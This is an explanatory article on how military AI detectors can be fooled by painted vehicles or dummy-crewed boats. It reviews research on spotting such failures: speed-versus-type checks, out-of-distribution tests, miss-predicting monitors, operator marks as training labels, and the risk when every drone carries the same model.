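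Comparing camera and radar detections does not expose a physical disguise. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have attacked with fishing boats, and some of their boats have carried dummies to look crewed. The camera detects a fishing boat and the radar detects a boat, so the two sensors agree.

Reifschneider compared each boat's apparent type with its movement. Records of real traffic gave a limit for how fast each type normally closes on a berth or an anchored ship, and the limit for recreational boats was 10.9 knots. In simulated attacks from within 4 nautical miles, this check flagged 94 to 95 per cent of boats that looked recreational and headed straight in at 15 or 20 knots. Together with a simpler speed limit, it also flagged 4.9 per cent of ordinary approaches and 12.3 per cent of those by recreational boats. At that rate, 100 recreational approaches a day would produce about 12 false alarms.

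An attacker who knows the limits can stay below them, but the boat then needs at least 31 minutes to cover the last 6 nautical miles, so the check slows the attack even when it raises no alarm. But when a simulated boat approached at an angle at 20 knots and turned towards its target with a mile to go, the check typically gave only half a minute's warning. These results also come from ships' own position broadcasts, used in place of radar tracks.

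For a striped truck, the obvious second sensor is a thermal camera. An expert from RUSI, a British defence institute, told France 24 in June 2026 that the paint's effect depends partly on how the drone combines thermal and ordinary cameras, and on whether the paint also hides heat. A warm, truck-sized object that the ordinary camera's detector misses would be worth showing to an operator. A second ordinary camera would help much less, because the same paint could fool both.

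### How does a test for unfamiliar pictures work?

Many automatic tests measure how much a new image differs from those the model was trained on. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tried a common test of this kind on radar images of military vehicles. Most of the team work for US Navy and Air Force laboratories.

Just before their classifier calculates its scores, it reduces each image to a list of 256 numbers. Images that look similar to the model have similar lists. The test scales every list to a length of one, then finds the distance from the new image's list, z, to the nearest list in a reference set, r:

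d = ‖z − r‖

The test flags the image if its distance d is above a threshold. To set that threshold, engineers calculate the same distance for each reference image and sort the results from smallest to largest. With 10,000 reference images and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the threshold is the 9,900th distance.

In a simplified example with two numbers per image, if the nearest reference image is at (1, 0) and the new one is at (0.8, 0.6), the distance between them is √(0.2² + 0.6²), or about 0.63. With a threshold of 0.3, the test would flag the new image because the distance exceeds the threshold.

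The test flagged every photograph of small everyday objects and every image of random noise, none of which had anything to do with the task. It was much less reliable on pictures of vehicles. Rainey's group trained 50 classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy noise added, and examined four of them closely. When they removed the noise, the test flagged 48 to 92 per cent of the images, although the classifiers identified 91 to 99 per cent correctly.

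The test also missed more than half of the 417 mistakes that one classifier made on 1,345 real radar images. It flagged 406 of the images, but the classifier had correctly identified more than half of those. On another set, taken from a steeper angle, the test flagged the most images for the classifier that made the fewest mistakes.

Rainey and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar data is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. If an enemy used a new disguise, an alarm would show an army that the pictures had changed, but someone would still have to check whether the model was missing anything.

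### No detection, nothing to test

These tests have a further problem with detectors, because they often examine only the objects that a detector reports. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that one detector trained on road scenes reported nothing in 59 per cent of the pictures in a set meant to contain unfamiliar objects, so the test had nothing to score in those pictures.

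When the unfamiliar objects resembled something the detector knew, such as a zebra for a detector trained on horses, the methods correctly picked out about 14 per cent of them. For very different objects, they picked out about 3 to 9 per cent. The familiar-looking objects were easier to find, but the detectors also mistook them for known ones more often. The rates for painted trucks could be quite different, because these tests used new kinds of object and a painted truck still has the shape of a truck.

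Zimmermann's group trained a monitor to predict when the detector has missed someone. The monitor compares the detector's internal numbers with those from DINO, a large general-purpose vision model, and learns from examples what the comparison looks like when there is a miss. The detector found 64.3 per cent of people in a standard set of photographs. Three standard tests barely helped, since the detector found only about 65 per cent of people in the photographs they accepted as safe. In the photographs the new monitor accepted, it found 84.5 per cent. The group had set the monitor to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time.

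The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar pictures. In rain, snow and fog the figure rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent, and the average across six changed styles, including sketches and cartoons, rose from 29.1 to 34.2. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test patterns designed to fool both the detector and DINO. Running DINO alongside the detector also takes more computing power, which would be hard to provide on a small drone but easier at a base that receives its video.

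Whether a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated what is lost when an alarm makes a robot restart its task. In one set of tests, a monitor caught 88 per cent of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent, and restarting was worthwhile only if that rate stayed below about 1 per cent.

Suppose a monitor with the same 88 per cent catch rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate checks 10,000 frames, of which 20 contain missed trucks. It would give about 18 correct alarms and 499 false ones. An analyst could check them all in about 45 minutes, which might be worthwhile, but a drone that turned back at every alarm would rarely complete a mission.

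### Ordinary actions as labels

Soldiers can reveal a model's mistakes without stopping to check its work. *Minimizing data requirements for soldier-interactive AI/ML applications through opportunistic sensing* (Lance, Larkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed collecting training data from things soldiers already do, such as firing a weapon or marking a map. Asking soldiers to label pictures during a fight could dangerously distract them.

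John Choi and colleagues tried the idea with ten people on a simulated mission. The participants marked the video frames in which targets first appeared, then marked where the targets were in those frames during a brief review. The researchers used these labelled frames to retrain a detector, which had been trained on one type of target, to find a new type.

Before retraining, the detector had no examples of the new target to learn from. Retraining on eight pictures gave it an average precision of 85.6 out of 100 on new images of that target, counting a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true position by at least half. Average recall, which also rewards more exact boxes, was 42.5. After just ten minutes of retraining, the scores were 58.3 and 27.5. Covering random parts of the pictures produced 192 times as many training examples, which would turn eight pictures into 1,536, and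 made the detector better at finding small or partly hidden targets.

Eight pictures is far fewer than the thousands Todd Humphreys thinks engineers would need for painted trucks. A simulation probably has less varied scenery and lighting than a real road, so eight pictures may be much less effective in Ukraine. Still, the experiment shows that collecting the first examples doesn't have to be a separate job.

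The same marks could serve as an alarm. If an operator marks a truck where the model reported nothing, the system has a record of the miss, with a picture, even if the operator never realises that the model failed. Several such records from one road would give engineers good reason to investigate. But the method works only if the operator sees the truck, and it produces fewer records as operators leave more of the searching to the software.

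### Searching old recordings

Machines have a considerable advantage once somebody has spotted a trick. A wartime radar echo usually left behind only the operator's notes and memory, but drone video can be stored, so engineers who learn about striped trucks in June can search the recordings from May. They can count the trucks the model missed, find out when the stripes first appeared and use the old frames for retraining.

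The search could use the same lists of numbers as the test for unfamiliar pictures. Engineers would take the list for one known striped truck and look for frames with similar lists, which could give people candidates to check before a retrained model was ready. This would shorten diagnosis and data collection, but it wouldn't help anyone discover the deception in the first place. It also depends on someone having kept the recordings, which the US Navy had not been doing on its patrol aircraft.

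### When every drone carries the same model

Copying one model to every drone also copies its mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising in 2021 how institutions' errors become perfectly correlated when they all use the same model. Suppose three drones pass a truck, and each has an even chance of missing it. All three miss it one time in eight if their errors are independent, but close to half the time if they carry the same model and film nearly the same view.

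Rainey's experiment suggests how much can depend on the choice of model. All 50 classifiers had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights. On the images from a steeper angle, the worst got 10.5 per cent right and the best 95.6 per cent. There were only 114 of those images, but the range is too wide to dismiss. An army that used copies of one classifier everywhere might have picked the worst or the best. If it used several, people could at least investigate the cases where the classifiers disagreed.

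Using a mixture of models gives only partial protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models often make the same mistakes, especially the more accurate ones. Vehicle detectors can share weaknesses too, as the tests of computed camouflage showed. In Reifschneider's more encouraging results, hull patterns computed on one family of detectors hid the boat from that family in 18 to 29 per cent of attempts, but from a differently built detector in only 5 to 8 per cent.

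Raghavan has since become less worried about shared models. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that relying on one algorithm is less of a problem than its critics suppose, but they are mainly concerned with decisions such as hiring and lending. In war, an enemy is looking for weaknesses, and a shared one is worth much more effort to find. On the other hand, one report of a missed truck is useful to every unit with the same model, and one retrained version can fix the fault for all of them.

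Identical equipment also failed together in the Second World War, as the Würzburg radars around Hamburg did. But everyone could see that the radars weren't working properly, and their operators could try different workarounds.

### Would a person have noticed?

People were much slower to notice a deception that left no obvious sign. The U-boat command blamed its losses on the wrong causes for months, and Allied intelligence failed to understand Germany's SN-2 radar for more than eight months. Chaff was unusually conspicuous, so comparing an operator who sees it fill the screen with a classifier that misses a truck exaggerates the difference between people and machines. The classifier is more like a U-boat's warning receiver tuned to the wrong wavelength, because neither gives any sign that it has missed something.

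Crude paint is different because the Hornet's operator can still recognize a target disguised with it. Wider autonomy would remove that check where it is hardest to replace. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that autonomy is most necessary in conditions where models' fragility is most dangerous and people are most inclined to trust the machine too much. ARI wants a law requiring human involvement in lethal decisions, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but radio jamming supports its point. If jamming cuts a drone's link and the drone searches alone and crashes without finding a target, nobody receives video of any truck it missed.
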